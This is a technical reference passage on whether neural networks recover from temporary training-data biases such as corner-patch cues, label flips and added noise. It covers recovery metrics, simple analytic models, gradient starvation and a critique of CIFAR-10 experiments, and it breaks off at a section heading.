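# Whether a neural network recovers from a temporary training-data bias once clean data returns

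## What recovery means and how it is measured

If the examples used to train a neural network share a fault, the network learns the fault. Some faults are temporary, as when someone replaces a misaligned camera or corrects a labelling script and training continues on clean data. A *transient bias* is a systematic fault that stays in the training data for a limited time and then goes away. Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether its effect on the network also goes away, partly because they measure different things.

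A classifier is learning to sort small photographs into ten classes, one of them "automobile". After some training on ordinary pictures, it makes 20 passes through a training set in which every automobile, and no other picture, has a faint square patch in its lower right corner. The patch has nothing to do with cars, but it predicts the label without error, so the network comes to rely on it. Then the patch disappears from the data, and the classifier has to recognise cars without it. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Can Converge Stably to the Wrong Belief under Latent Reliability*, ran an experiment of this form on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour images.

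### How training works

A network of this kind computes a probability for each class from the pixels of an image, using a very large number of adjustable values, its weights. The *loss* measures how badly those probabilities fit the labels in the data: it is high when the network gives the labelled class a low probability. *Gradient descent* lowers the loss step by step. For a small batch of images it works out how the loss would respond to a slight change in each weight (the gradient), then shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the loss:

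new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

Each shift in the weights is one update, and an *epoch* is one pass through the whole training set. With CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and batches of 128, an epoch takes 391 updates. Training uses no information about the truth beyond what is in the data. While the patch is there, relying on it lowers the loss, so gradient descent strengthens that reliance.

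A *checkpoint* is a copy of the weights that experimenters save during a run so they can resume training or train two copies in different ways. A *seed* is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the images. Two runs on identical data but with different seeds end at different accuracies, sometimes very different ones, so a result from a single seed is weak evidence.

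### Kinds and timings of bias

*Degraded inputs* give the network less information. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, shrank each image to 8 by 8 pixels and enlarged it again, which blurred out the fine detail. *Wrong labels* attach a false answer to an intact image. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, flipped the label of each automobile with probability one half.

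A *cue* tied to a class is a subtler fault. A cue is an input feature, such as the corner patch, that predicts the label in the biased data but is irrelevant to the task. Every label is correct and every car is almost fully visible, but the network can use the coincidence between cue and label instead of the *core features* that determine the label (the wheels, the outline of the body). A learned rule that relies on a cue is a *shortcut*.

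Any of these faults can begin in the first epoch, when the weights are still random, or after a period of clean training. Achille and colleagues blurred the images from the first epoch, and in a separate experiment applied 40 epochs of blur at different points in training. Zhang and colleagues trained on clean data for 30 epochs before they introduced a bias. A fault in the first epochs can influence which features the network forms, whereas a later fault acts on a network that already has usable features. Achille and colleagues use the term *critical period* for an early stretch of training in which a temporary fault lowers the network's final performance.

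### The recovery score

The stretch of clean training after the bias is the *recovery phase*, and the amount of it that the experimenters allow is the *recovery budget*. The usual yardstick is *clean accuracy*, the accuracy on test images without the bias. To express how much of the damage the recovery phase repairs, Zhang and colleagues use a ratio:

recovery score = (after − before) / (clean − before)

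Here "clean" is the performance of a clean reference, "before" is the network's performance at the end of the exposure, and "after" is its performance at the end of the recovery phase. Suppose the clean reference recognises 90% of automobiles, and the exposed network recognises 60% before recovery and 84% after it. The network lost 30 points and regained 24, so the score is 24/30 = 0.8. A score of 0 means the network regained none of the lost performance, and a score of 1 means it regained all of it. Scores above 1 are possible because a network can end up performing better than its reference.

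The ratio is misleading when there was little accuracy to regain. Suppose the clean reference reaches 90%, and the biased network has 89% when clean data returns and 87% at the end. The score is then (87 − 89)/(90 − 89) = −2, although this network ends only 3 points below the clean reference and the network with the score of 0.8 ends 6 points below it. Chance alone can produce such a result. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class, and at 90% accuracy the sampling error of an estimate from 1,000 images is about one point, as large as the denominator. Zhang and colleagues also ran trials on Tiny-ImageNet, a larger dataset with 200 classes, where they had only 50 validation images for the class in question, so a single image changed the accuracy by 2 points.

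Averaging over seeds does not fix this problem. If four seeds score 0.8 and a fifth scores 20 because it lost 0.1 points and then gained 2, the mean is 4.64, while the median is still 0.8. The denominator can also be negative. When Zhang and colleagues corrupted the learning signal of a simulated walking robot at their mildest setting, its average performance at the end of the exposure was 5.5 to 14.5% above the clean reference at the three exposure lengths they tabulate. There was no loss to recover from, so a recovery score would be meaningless. Raw accuracies should appear alongside any score, and it is reasonable to compute a score only when the loss reaches a minimum fixed in advance.

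Zhang and colleagues also count the recovery epochs a network needs to reach 95% of its clean accuracy. This avoids the division, but a count of one epoch can mean either a fast repair or no damage. For example, if the clean accuracy is 90%, the threshold is 85.5%, and a network that never fell below it passes at the first measurement. The result also depends on which accuracy goes into the formula. If only the automobile class suffers, a 30-point fall in that class lowers the average over ten equally large classes by 3 points.

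### Why two tests of the same network can disagree

Clean accuracy is measured on images without the patch, so it does not measure whether the network still responds to the patch. Suppose the classifier is back at 89% clean accuracy after the recovery phase, but adding the patch to 1,000 test images of ships, horses and other things that are not cars changes 300 of its predictions. Its *shortcut sensitivity*, the share of test predictions that change when the cue is added to the image, is 0.30. The network can again classify unmarked images by their core features, but it has kept a response to the patch. A network can also stop responding to the patch and still recognise cars poorly.

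Tests that still contain the cue are even less informative. Zhang and colleagues selected chest radiographs so that every enlarged heart in the training and validation data came from one X-ray projection and every normal chest from the other. The network scored 97.9% on the validation images but 39.6%, which is below chance, on test images that broke this pattern. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) notes more generally that a model that relies on a shortcut can be accurate on average but no better than guessing where the cue is absent or points to the wrong answer.

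Shortcut sensitivity needs a baseline, because adding anything to a picture changes a few predictions. In Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 work, the matched clean checkpoint changed 1.2% of its predictions. The measure also counts changes unrelated to the learned rule, such as a prediction that switches from ship to aeroplane. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, uses a stricter test. It measures how often the model predicts the cue's class on real examples where the cue is present but the true label contradicts it, then compares this with how often the model predicts that class when the cue is absent. A higher rate when the cue is present suggests an effect of the shortcut rather than general disturbance.

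### What to compare the network with

Recovery is always measured relative to a reference point. If the patch experiment has 30 clean epochs, 20 biased epochs and 20 recovery epochs, there are at least four possible reference points.

| Comparison | Its training | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| The same network before exposure | 30 clean epochs | Whether accuracy is back at its old level |
| Equal clean training | 50 clean epochs | Whether the biased phase did harm, compared with leaving it out |
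| Equal total training | 70 clean epochs | What the biased epochs cost, compared with clean ones in their place |
| A fresh network | 20 clean epochs from new random weights | Whether continuing from the biased weights beats starting again |

Zhang and colleagues measure recovery against the network's own accuracy over its last five clean epochs before the bias. This is convenient and cancels differences between seeds, but by the end of the recovery phase the network has had 20 more clean epochs than it had at the baseline. Ordinary learning during those epochs can be mistaken for recovery or hide a remaining deficit. The comparison is also unavailable when the bias starts with the first epoch, because there are no earlier clean epochs.

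Achille and colleagues trained every impaired network for 160 clean epochs after removing the fault in the data, then compared it with a fresh network trained for 160 clean epochs. If the impaired network performs worse, the earlier epochs left it worse off than no training at all. A replication, *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks* (2025), adds a second baseline, a network trained only on clean data for the same total number of epochs as the impaired one. A network that matches the first baseline but falls short of the second has lost only training time.

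Training for the same number of epochs still does not guarantee networks an equal chance to recover, because many schedules lower the learning rate over time. Achille and colleagues reduced it by 3% per epoch, which leaves less than 5% of the initial rate after 100 epochs. If the schedule does not restart when the clean data arrive, late recovery training makes only tiny updates, and poor recovery may reflect the schedule rather than the bias. For this reason, the researchers repeated the experiment with a constant learning rate, and they still found a critical period, on a longer time scale.

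### Hysteresis

*Hysteresis* here means that the final state depends on earlier training conditions even after the original conditions return. The term comes from the study of physical systems, whose response to the present load can depend on earlier loads. *Neural Network-Based Modeling of Hysteretic Systems* (2026) covers networks that imitate such systems with artificial neurons whose output depends on past inputs. The output of the finished classifier considered here does not depend on the pictures it processed earlier, so any hysteresis comes from how training shaped it.

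Experimenters test for recovery by training networks with different histories under identical final conditions and checking whether they end up alike. *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) did this with direct preference optimization, a method that fine-tunes a language model on pairs of better and worse answers, but it varied a training setting, β, rather than the data. Models trained for 200 steps at β = 0.01 scored +0.29 on a logic measure, while models trained for 200 steps at β = 0.02 and then 200 at 0.01 scored −0.12. With five seeds, a paired t-test gives p = 0.032 and the rank-based Wilcoxon test gives p = 0.0625, the lowest value its two-sided form can produce from five pairs. However, the second group also trained for twice as long. Separating the effect of starting at β = 0.02 from that of longer training would require a run of 400 steps at β = 0.01.

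Networks do not always show hysteresis. *Unsupervised neural-implicit laser absorption tomography for quantitative imaging of unsteady flames* (2025) switched a weighting parameter halfway through training, from values a hundred times too high or too low, in ensembles of ten networks. The networks soon followed the same path as those trained with the final value throughout. If the loss has a single minimum and training reaches it, earlier training cannot affect the result. For example, in *Selective Tie Learning* (2026), the mean accuracies from fresh and continued training differed by less than a hundred-millionth of a percentage point. The loss of an image classifier has many minima, so this guarantee does not apply to it.

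Effects of earlier training can also persist outside the weights. *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) lists several other carriers, including the order of the data and the internal state of the optimizer, the program that applies the updates. Many optimizers keep a running average of past gradients, so the first clean updates still include a share of gradients from the biased data. At a common setting, that share shrinks by a tenth with each update and is below 1% after 50. To remove it entirely, Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, reset the optimizer before the final training phase, which was identical for both networks in each pair.

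### Slow, incomplete and permanent

Two networks with the same recovery score of 0.8 after 20 epochs can change very differently with further training. In one, the gap to the clean reference may shrink to a fifth of its size every 20 epochs, from 30 points to 6, then to 1.2. In the other, the gap may fall from 30 points to 6 within ten epochs and stay there. The first is a case of *slow recovery*, which a larger training budget would have shown to be complete. The experiment supports describing the second as *incomplete recovery within the budget*. Reporting accuracy at every epoch, not just the last, helps distinguish the two.

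Even a flat curve does not prove lasting damage, because learning can stall and then resume. *Common-Mode Collapse and Recovery in Direct Feedback Alignment* (2026) documents such a stall under an alternative training rule, which sends the output error to each layer through fixed connections. After the disturbance ended, learning went through a plateau before it recovered. Halving all the learning rates roughly doubled the length of the plateau. An experimenter who used low learning rates and a short training run could easily stop during the plateau and mistakenly report lasting damage.

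Damage is permanent only if no amount of further training repairs it, which a finite run cannot show. A network that has not recovered by epoch 160 could still start to improve at epoch 161. Achille and colleagues write that performance suffers "regardless of how much additional training is performed", but their evidence is a deficit after 160 clean epochs. Mutlu, more cautiously, followed pairs of networks for 50,000 updates on the same final data, about 128 epochs, and explicitly declined to treat any remaining difference as permanent. Failure to recover across more seeds, longer runs and higher learning rates can make permanence more plausible, but establishing it requires an argument about the training rule itself, such as a proof that the gradient is exactly zero where the network is stuck.

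## What two simple models predict

Two models with only one or two weights are simple enough to solve exactly, and they predict different outcomes once clean data returns. In the first, a fault in the data pushes a weight away from its best value, and clean training brings it all the way back. In the second, the fault adds a cue to the data, and training on clean data without the cue leaves the cue's weight unchanged. Both calculations and the variations below are this reference's own.

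### A constant push on one weight

Let e be the distance of a single weight from its best value, and let the loss on clean data be e²/2. The gradient is then e, and each clean update at learning rate r (between 0 and 1) removes a fraction r of the distance. Suppose that a fault in the data adds a constant bias, which changes the gradient to e − b. Each biased update gives

new e = e − r(e − b) = (1 − r)e + rb

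The weight comes to rest at e = b, where the biased gradient is zero. Every update multiplies the remaining gap, b − e, by 1 − r. If the weight starts at its best value, the gap is b at first and b(1 − r)^T after T biased steps, so the weight has moved by b(1 − (1 − r)^T). Once the data are clean again, each of the t clean steps multiplies e by 1 − r:

displacement = b(1 − (1 − r)^T)(1 − r)^t

With b = 1, r = 0.1 and 20 clean steps, 10 steps of exposure leave a displacement of 0.079, 50 steps leave 0.121, and endless exposure would leave 0.122. The displacement passes 95% of its maximum after 29 steps of exposure, so further exposure adds little. The 20 clean steps remove 88% of the displacement regardless of exposure length, and with enough more clean steps the rest shrinks towards zero.

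Real losses curve more sharply in some directions than in others. If the curvature is h instead of 1, the gradient becomes he − b, the resting point moves to b/h and the factor per step becomes 1 − rh. With h = 0.01 and the other values unchanged, exposures of 10 and 50 steps leave displacements of 0.98 and 4.78 after the same 20 clean steps. Halving the displacement takes 693 clean steps, compared with 7 at h = 1. Recovery is still eventually complete, but an experiment with only a few clean steps would find nearly all of the displacement remaining, and a larger displacement after longer exposure.

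*Stable but Wrong* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general result about training under a persistent bias. The loss can have any number of weights, but it must be strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards in every direction like a bowl and has a single minimum. The gradient must also change at a limited rate, and the learning rate must be suitably small. If the bias in the gradient settles at a nonzero value, training converges to a single point that is not the minimum of the true loss. The proof treats the bias as a tilt of the bowl, which moves the lowest point but doesn't change the curvature. Training therefore converges to the wrong point as reliably as it would have converged to the right one, so a stable training loss is not evidence of a correct result.

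The same convergence argument also covers a bias that fades to zero, although the proposition does not include this case. As the bias disappears, training converges to the true minimum. Zhang and colleagues claim only that a stable error can exist, because the losses of deep networks are generally not convex.

### A cue that disappears

The second model is logistic regression, which multiplies each input feature by a weight and adds the results. It predicts class +1 if the total is positive and class −1 if it is negative. Every example has a core feature equal to its true label, y. During the exposure, each example also has a cue equal to 2y, so either feature alone is enough to classify it correctly.

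Write w for the core weight and c for the cue weight, both zero at the start. The *margin* m is the total multiplied by the true label, so it is positive when the answer is right. During exposure m = w + 2c, and the loss is log(1 + e^(−m)). Under *gradient flow*, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the weights change at the rates

dw/dt = 1/(1 + e^m)  and  dc/dt = 2/(1 + e^m)

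The cue weight grows twice as fast, so c = 2w throughout and m = 5w. Four fifths of the margin comes from the cue. The margin itself grows at the rate 5/(1 + e^m). Integrating from m = 0 gives, after an exposure of length T,

m + e^m = 1 + 5T

For T = 10 the solution is m = 3.85, with 0.77 from the core feature and 3.08 from the cue.

When the cue is removed from the data, its input is zero in every example, so its weight c gets no gradient and stays at 1.54. The margin on clean examples is then w, which grows at the rate 1/(1 + e^w), so w + e^w increases by 1 per time unit.

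Clean accuracy is 100% throughout, because the core weight is positive from the first instant of training. The recovery score is undefined, since the model never lost any accuracy. But suppose a test example has a reversed cue, one that points to the wrong class. Its margin is w − 2c = 0.77 − 3.08 = −2.31, and the model misclassifies it. This continues until the core weight exceeds 3.08, which takes

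(3.08 + e^3.08) − (0.77 + e^0.77) ≈ 22 time units

The same steps give the other rows of the table. The last column shows what happens if the cue remains in the data but appears at random.

| Exposure length T | Core weight at the end of exposure | Core weight after equal training without a cue | Contribution of the cue | Time to outgrow the cue, cue absent | Time to outgrow the cue, cue at random |
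|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.77 | 2.18 | 3.08 | 22 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 1.24 | 4.57 | 4.96 | 143 | 1.9 |
| 1,000 | 1.70 | 6.90 | 6.81 | 909 | 2.4 |

Unlike in the push model, recovery time here keeps growing with exposure length. For long exposures it is close to (5T)^(4/5), so ten times the exposure means a little over six times the recovery time. The exponent grows with the strength of the cue and is a²/(1 + a²) for a cue equal to ay. If a is 1 or less, the cue never outweighs the core feature, and recovery takes no time.

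Shortcut sensitivity would reveal the problem. If the clean test set has equal numbers of both classes, adding the cue for class +1 changes half of the predictions until the core weight is large enough to outweigh the cue, and none afterwards. The cue still shifts the model's output after that, but not by enough to change the prediction.

In the random case, the cue is +2 or −2 with equal probability, whatever the label. Half of the examples are then *counterexamples*, correctly labelled examples in which the cue appears with a class it used to exclude. The two weights follow

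dw/dt = ½[1/(1 + e^(w+2c)) + 1/(1 + e^(w−2c))]

dc/dt = 1/(1 + e^(w+2c)) − 1/(1 + e^(w−2c))

Solving these equations numerically gives the times in the last column. At first the counterexamples have large negative margins, so their gradients are close to the maximum. These gradients raise the core weight and lower the cue weight at the same time, and the cue weight keeps falling towards zero.

The model therefore predicts very different results from two kinds of data that both lack the original bias. The network quickly unlearns a corner patch that appears equally often on every class, but if the patch disappears from the data, nothing in training directly pushes the network to unlearn it. Zhang and colleagues also found that counterexamples containing the patch were more effective on an image classifier than the same images without it.

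### How a cue starves the core feature

After 1,000 time units with the cue, the core weight is only 1.70. Training without the cue reaches that value in 6.2 time units. The core feature was in every example, but the growth of both weights depends on the same factor, 1/(1 + e^m), which shrinks as the margin m grows. This factor starts at 0.5, falls to 0.021 after 10 time units and is about 0.0002 after 1,000. Once the cue makes the predictions confident and correct, they produce almost no gradient for any feature.

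Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, named this effect *gradient starvation*. They studied a case where the dominant feature is more frequent, not stronger. Every example of a class contains one feature, a fraction λ of them also contains a second, and neither feature occurs in the other class. Training stops when the network gives every example of the class a probability of at least 1 − δ. An example with only the second feature then gets a probability of at most

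1/(1 + e^(−λ log((1−δ)/δ)))

The second feature identifies the class perfectly, but if only a tenth of the examples contain it and training continues to 99.99% confidence, the bound is 72%. The proof covers a network with one hidden layer and makes strong assumptions, for example that the two classes activate different hidden units from the start.

Tachet des Combes and colleagues also trained a standard deep network on photographs of cats and dogs after brightening all the dogs and darkening all the cats. It classified 100% of similarly altered test pictures correctly, but only 43.2% of the originals. The network had learned to use the brightness, even though every training picture also showed the animal's shape.

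In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) say that one feature starves another if making the first stronger lowers the network's response to the second at the end of training. They prove that starvation occurs between two features of unequal strength whose learning is coupled. Their proof assumes two classes and a network so wide that its output is approximately a linear function of its weights.

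The effect also appears in an ordinary network with 500 hidden units. The task was to separate two crescent-shaped groups of points, for which both coordinates are useful. When the groups were shifted slightly so that a straight line could separate them, the network relied on the horizontal coordinate and ignored the vertical one. Longer training did not help, and neither did several standard techniques, including weight decay.

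Pezeshki and colleagues propose a remedy called *spectral decoupling*, which penalises the network's squared outputs so that it cannot lower the loss indefinitely by becoming more confident in one feature. They tested it on coloured digits whose colour matched the label in 80 to 90% of training cases but only 10% of test cases. Ordinary training gave 23.7% test accuracy and spectral decoupling 68.4%, while a network trained on grey digits reached 73.0%. The comparison somewhat overstates the method's advantage, because the researchers chose its settings with access to the test data. The network trained with spectral decoupling had still learned the colour. On coloured images without a digit, it scored 9.4%, the same as the ordinary network, but with much lower confidence, so the shape could outweigh the colour when a digit was present.

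In the cue model, starvation ends as soon as the cue disappears. After an exposure of 1,000 time units, removing the cue lowers the margin from 8.5 to 1.7 and raises the shared factor from 0.0002 to 0.15. The core weight then grows as fast as it would in an unexposed model that had reached the same value. The large cue weight left from the exposure still delays recovery, because the core weight has to outgrow it and grows more slowly as the clean examples become easy.

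### Weight decay and the choice of loss

*Weight decay* shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each update. In the cue model with a decay rate of 0.01, the cue weight halves every 69 time units after the cue vanishes, whereas without decay it stays fixed. Decay also limits the effect of longer exposure, because the margin stops growing at 4.67, where decay balances the gradient. Outgrowing the cue takes about 15 time units after an exposure of 10, and about 25 after an exposure of 100 or 1,000. The cue model then behaves much more like the push model, because exposure length soon stops mattering and the response to the cue eventually disappears.

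Weight decay does not prevent starvation while the cue is present. It shrinks both weights at the same relative rate, so the cue still contributes four fifths of the margin. The core weight settles at 0.93, compared with 3.36 in a model trained without the cue. This is consistent with the crescent experiment, where weight decay also failed and the dominant feature stayed in the data throughout.

The long recovery times also depend on the loss. Logistic loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so it has no minimum at finite weights when a straight line can separate the data. A squared loss, (1 − m)²/2, reaches its minimum when the margin m is 1. In the cue model, the core feature then contributes 0.2 of that margin and the cue 0.8, however long the exposure lasts. Once the cue is gone, the core weight rises towards 1 and passes 0.8 after 1.4 time units. The cue weight still stays at 0.4.

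A squared loss does not remove the preference for shortcuts, however. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) analyses linear networks trained on clusters of unequal size. The neural tangent kernel, or NTK, describes how an update on one example changes the output on another, and its top eigenfunctions are the patterns a network learns fastest. When most examples belong to the clusters that contain the shortcut, the shortcut is among these patterns.

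The larger cluster's feature also keeps a larger weight after training has converged, provided that the examples within a cluster vary. Suppose two clusters have perpendicular centres at distance 1 from the origin, hold 80% and 20% of the data, and have an average internal variance of 0.1. The formula Lim and colleagues derive gives the larger cluster's feature a weight of 0.89 and the smaller cluster's feature a weight of 0.67. Without any variance, both weights would be 1. Lim and colleagues find that the preference for the larger cluster's feature can persist even under a penalty on confidence such as spectral decoupling.

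This result applies to data that remain unbalanced. If clean data change the proportions of the clusters and still vary in every direction, the squared loss of a linear model has a single new minimum, and further training moves the weights there. The model can therefore keep a preference for as long as the data are biased and still recover fully afterwards.

### Reliance that fades during exposure

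In the cue model the cue is always right during exposure. Many real cues are right only most of the time, and reliance on such cues can fade even when the data don't change. Jain, Nobahari and colleagues (2024) solved a model in which this happens in *Bias in Motion*. The data form two clouds of points, centred on opposite sides of the origin. A fixed linear rule, called the teacher, determines the labels in both clouds. The cue is which cloud a point belongs to, and it is enough to guess most labels because the line between the centres is slightly correlated with the teacher.

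The classifier is linear and learns by gradient descent on a squared loss, using each example once. The solution is exact in the limit of very many input dimensions, where random fluctuations average out. It contains two timescales:

time to align with the cue = 1/(η(v + Δ))

time to align with the teacher = 1/(ηΔ)

Here η is twice the learning rate, v is the squared distance of each centre from the origin, and Δ is the variance within a cloud. Time is measured as the number of examples divided by the number of input dimensions. Jain and colleagues plot a case with v = 16, Δ = 0.1 and η = 0.5, in which the cue alone classifies 90% of the examples correctly. The two times are then 0.12 and 20, so with 1,000 input dimensions, the classifier aligns with the cue after about 124 examples and with the teacher after about 20,000.

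Between those times the classifier points almost exactly along the cue, and later almost exactly along the teacher. According to the solution, if the classifier starts from zero, its weight along the cue direction rises to its final value and stays there, while the classifier grows so much in the teacher's direction that the cue becomes a small part of the whole. In the logistic model, the core weight outgrows the cue weight in the same way.

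The driving force is different here, though, because the cue never leaves the data, and the examples where it points to the wrong label keep producing a gradient that favours the teacher. If an experimenter removed such an imperfect cue, the network could rely on it less after a long exposure than after a short one that ended when reliance peaked. A patch that appears on every automobile and on nothing else has no such exceptions, so there is no reason to expect reliance on it to fade in the same way.

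Jain and colleagues also trained networks with one hidden layer on real images. In a CIFAR-10 experiment, the networks at first did better on a group of brighter images and later on a group with more examples. This supports the prediction that the group a network does better on can change during training, but they did not remove the bias partway through, so the experiment does not test recovery.

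### What the models leave out

Both models lack hidden layers. The cue model receives the core feature as an input, whereas an image classifier has to learn detectors for wheels and outlines. If an early fault changes which detectors exist, training on clean data has to change the detectors as well as their weights. Studies of deep linear networks show that stacking layers changes the speed of learning even without nonlinearity, because the gradient for one layer depends on the weights of the others.

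The push model recovers because its loss has one minimum. In a deep network, a biased phase can move the weights into a region from which clean training leads to a different minimum, possibly with equally low training loss. Hidden units can also stop updating because they output zero for every example they receive, as Tachet des Combes and colleagues describe.

Hidden layers could also make recovery easier than the cue model predicts. In that model, the cue has its own weight, which clean data cannot change. In an image classifier, the filters that respond to a corner patch also respond to edges and corners elsewhere in the picture, so training on clean images changes them even if the patch never appears again. Whether this weakens the response to the patch depends on what else those filters do.

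## Image classifiers trained on clean, then biased, then clean data

In the August 2026 version of *Stable but Wrong*, Zhang and colleagues trained deep networks in the same sequence as the two simple models, but added a clean phase at the start so that the networks could already recognise the classes when the bias arrived. They used ResNet-18, a common image classifier with 18 layers. Each network trained for 30 clean epochs, then for 10, 20, 30 or 50 biased epochs, and then had 20 clean epochs to recover. The optimizer was Adam, which sets the size of each weight's update from running averages of past gradients. The learning rate was 0.001 and the weight decay was 0.0005.

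The researchers tried five kinds of bias on CIFAR-10, each with five seeds at each of the four exposure lengths, for 100 runs. Three of the biases don't depend on the network: a corner patch on automobiles, random flips of automobile labels, and noise added to automobile images. In the other two, the network's own predictions determine the replacement labels.

The table gives the percentage of unaltered automobile test images that the networks classified correctly. The first figure in each cell is the average over seeds at the end of exposure, and the second is the average over the last ten epochs of the recovery phase. The researchers do not tabulate the second figure for self-relabelling.

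| Bias | 10 epochs | 20 epochs | 30 epochs | 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner patch | 92.3 → 92.7 | 90.8 → 91.7 | 90.0 → 92.3 | 73.1 → 89.1 |
| Random label flips | 91.9 → 91.8 | 93.1 → 92.4 | 93.6 → 91.4 | 92.7 → 91.5 |
| Added noise | 91.4 → 90.9 | 89.9 → 92.5 | 93.3 → 91.4 | 93.1 → 90.2 |
| Prediction-dependent flips | 89.2 → 92.3 | 94.1 → 91.8 | 92.2 → 90.9 | 89.7 → 92.2 |
| Self-relabelling | 93.7 | 90.8 | 92.7 | 91.9 |

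Zhang and colleagues conclude that longer exposure to biased data did not make recovery persistently worse. Their main evidence is how many recovery epochs a network needed to reach 95% of its own clean accuracy. The average was between 1.0 and 1.4 in all 20 conditions, and the lowest possible count is 1.

Most of these conditions are weak tests of recovery because the biased data did little damage. In 19 of the 20, average accuracy at the end of exposure was at least 89%. If the clean accuracy was about 92%, the threshold was about 87%, and a typical network was above it before the recovery phase began. Average accuracy is available both before and after the clean epochs for 16 conditions, and in 9 of them it was lower afterward. Only the patch at 50 epochs tests recovery from a large average loss in accuracy.

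The tables also omit the clean accuracy, so a reader cannot compute recovery scores from them. They don't include a network trained only on clean data for the same total number of epochs, which would show how much the accuracy on one class varies from epoch to epoch without any bias. That variation could be large. The researchers measured accuracy at the end of exposure only once, and its standard deviation across seeds was as high as 7 points even in conditions with an average of about 90%. After recovery, where they averaged accuracy over ten epochs, the standard deviation was below 3 points in every condition except the patch at 50 epochs.

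### A patch that arrives late

The researchers added 0.05 to the pixel values in the 4-by-4-pixel patch, which is about 13 of 255 brightness steps if those values run from 0 to 1. The networks lost little accuracy on unmarked cars after up to 30 epochs of exposure. After 50 epochs, their accuracy on these cars averaged 73.1%, with a standard deviation of 12.9 points.

Results from five seeds give moderate evidence that the longest exposure, 50 epochs, did more damage than the shorter ones. A t-test for unequal variances, calculated from the published means and standard deviations, gives p of about 0.03 for 50 epochs against 10, and about 0.04 for 50 against 30. Neither value is corrected for multiple comparisons. The average was only 2.3 points lower with 30 epochs than with 10, well within the variation between seeds.

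The initial clean phase may explain why shorter exposures had so little effect. In the cue model, which had no such phase, the cue dominated after an exposure of 10 time units. If the model first trains for 30 time units without the cue, the core weight is already 3.32 when the cue appears, which leaves little gradient for either feature. After the same 10-unit exposure, the cue contributes 0.8 and the core feature 3.5. The cue would outweigh the core feature only after an exposure of about 1,400 time units.

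Weight decay reduces this head start. With decay, the cue model's weights settle at the same values from any starting point, so the cue eventually dominates regardless of the earlier clean training. Zhang and colleagues used weight decay, which could help explain why damage appears only after long exposure. They did not vary the decay rate or the length of the clean phase, so their results can't confirm this explanation.

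Recovery was fast. In all five runs with 50 epochs of exposure, the network had reached 95% of its clean accuracy by the first measurement, after 391 clean updates. Only automobiles have the patch, so during exposure its absence reliably means that the picture does not show an automobile. A network that learns this rule will reject unmarked cars. The cue model might suggest slower recovery, since clean data leave its cue weight unchanged, but in that model both classes carry a cue.

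Clean data contradict the rule that an image without a patch is not an automobile, because every car in the recovery phase is unpatched and labeled "automobile". Cars make up a tenth of the training set, so an average batch of 128 images contains about 13 of them, and each produces a large loss if the network fails to classify it as an automobile. Clean data do not contradict the rule that a patch means an automobile, because they include no patched images of other classes. The network may therefore still respond to the patch even though its accuracy on clean images recovers quickly.

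The final accuracy after 50 epochs of exposure is harder to interpret. It averaged 89.1%, compared with 92.7% after 10 epochs, but the standard deviation was 5.6 points. Four networks at 91.6% and one at 79.1% would produce the same mean and standard deviation. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a gain of about 3 points to a loss of about 10. The epoch count can't show whether longer exposure lowers final accuracy, because it records only when a network first reaches the threshold, and accuracy can fall afterwards.

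Longer exposure to the patch probably increased the damage without measurably delaying the first return to near-clean accuracy. Five seeds are too few to tell whether longer exposure also lowered accuracy at the end of recovery.

### Wrong labels and the most common answer

Random flips gave each automobile image a 50% chance of a false label, yet the networks still recognised 92 to 94% of the test cars at the end of exposure. The harm from such flips depends on where the false labels go. If they spread evenly over the other nine classes, about 50% of cars keep the label "automobile" and about 5.6% get each of the other labels. A classifier that reproduces these frequencies still gives the right answer, because "automobile" remains the most probable class. The flips also add few errors to the other classes, each of which gains about 280 cars alongside its 5,000 correct images.

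If every flipped car label became "truck", the two labels would be equally common among the car images, and training would not favor the correct one. Zhang and colleagues do not state how they distributed the false labels, but the high accuracy is consistent with an even distribution across the wrong classes.

*A Non-Intrusive Correction Algorithm for Classification Problems with Corrupted Data* (2020) shows the same dependence in a small network with three hidden layers. With 70% of the labels corrupted, test accuracy was still close to 100% as long as the distribution of false labels met a certain condition. In a two-class example with 90% corruption, the false labels favoured the second class by 70 to 30, and the network needed a correction step. If the replacement labels were assigned regardless of the true class, an example of the first class had its true label only 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3 =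 37% of the time.

Random flips caused no visible loss on CIFAR-10, so the main question about recovery is whether a hidden loss appeared later. Final accuracy was 91.8% after 10 epochs of exposure and 91.5% after 50. With five seeds, the 95% interval allows for a loss of up to 2 points from the longer exposure. Accuracy counts only the network's top answer, so it also misses any change in confidence. For example, a network that has learned the label frequencies should give automobiles a probability near one half.

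### Noise that also marks a class

For the third bias, the researchers added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 to the pixels of automobile images. Removing noise at test time generally makes an image easier to classify, even for a network trained on noisy images. *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs* (2026) reports that networks trained on corrupted images were always most accurate on clean test images, whatever the level of corruption in training. The paper's explanation is that such a network compares an image with the average of each class, and this comparison works best on clean images.

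This explains only part of the result on CIFAR-10. Only the automobile pictures had noise, so the noise also indicated the class. A network could have learned that noisy pictures show automobiles and clean ones do not, and then misclassified clean automobiles, as some networks did after the long exposure to the patch. This evidently did not happen on a large scale, since accuracy was between 89.9% and 93.3% at the end of exposure. It is unclear why a faint patch would do more harm than much stronger noise over the whole picture. A useful check would be to add noise to pictures of ships and horses and count how many the network classifies as automobiles.

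Longer exposure to noise did not visibly increase the damage or worsen the recovery. These data are less precise than the label-flip data, however, and the interval for final accuracy includes a loss of 4 to 5 points between the shortest and the longest exposure.

### Labels that depend on the network's predictions

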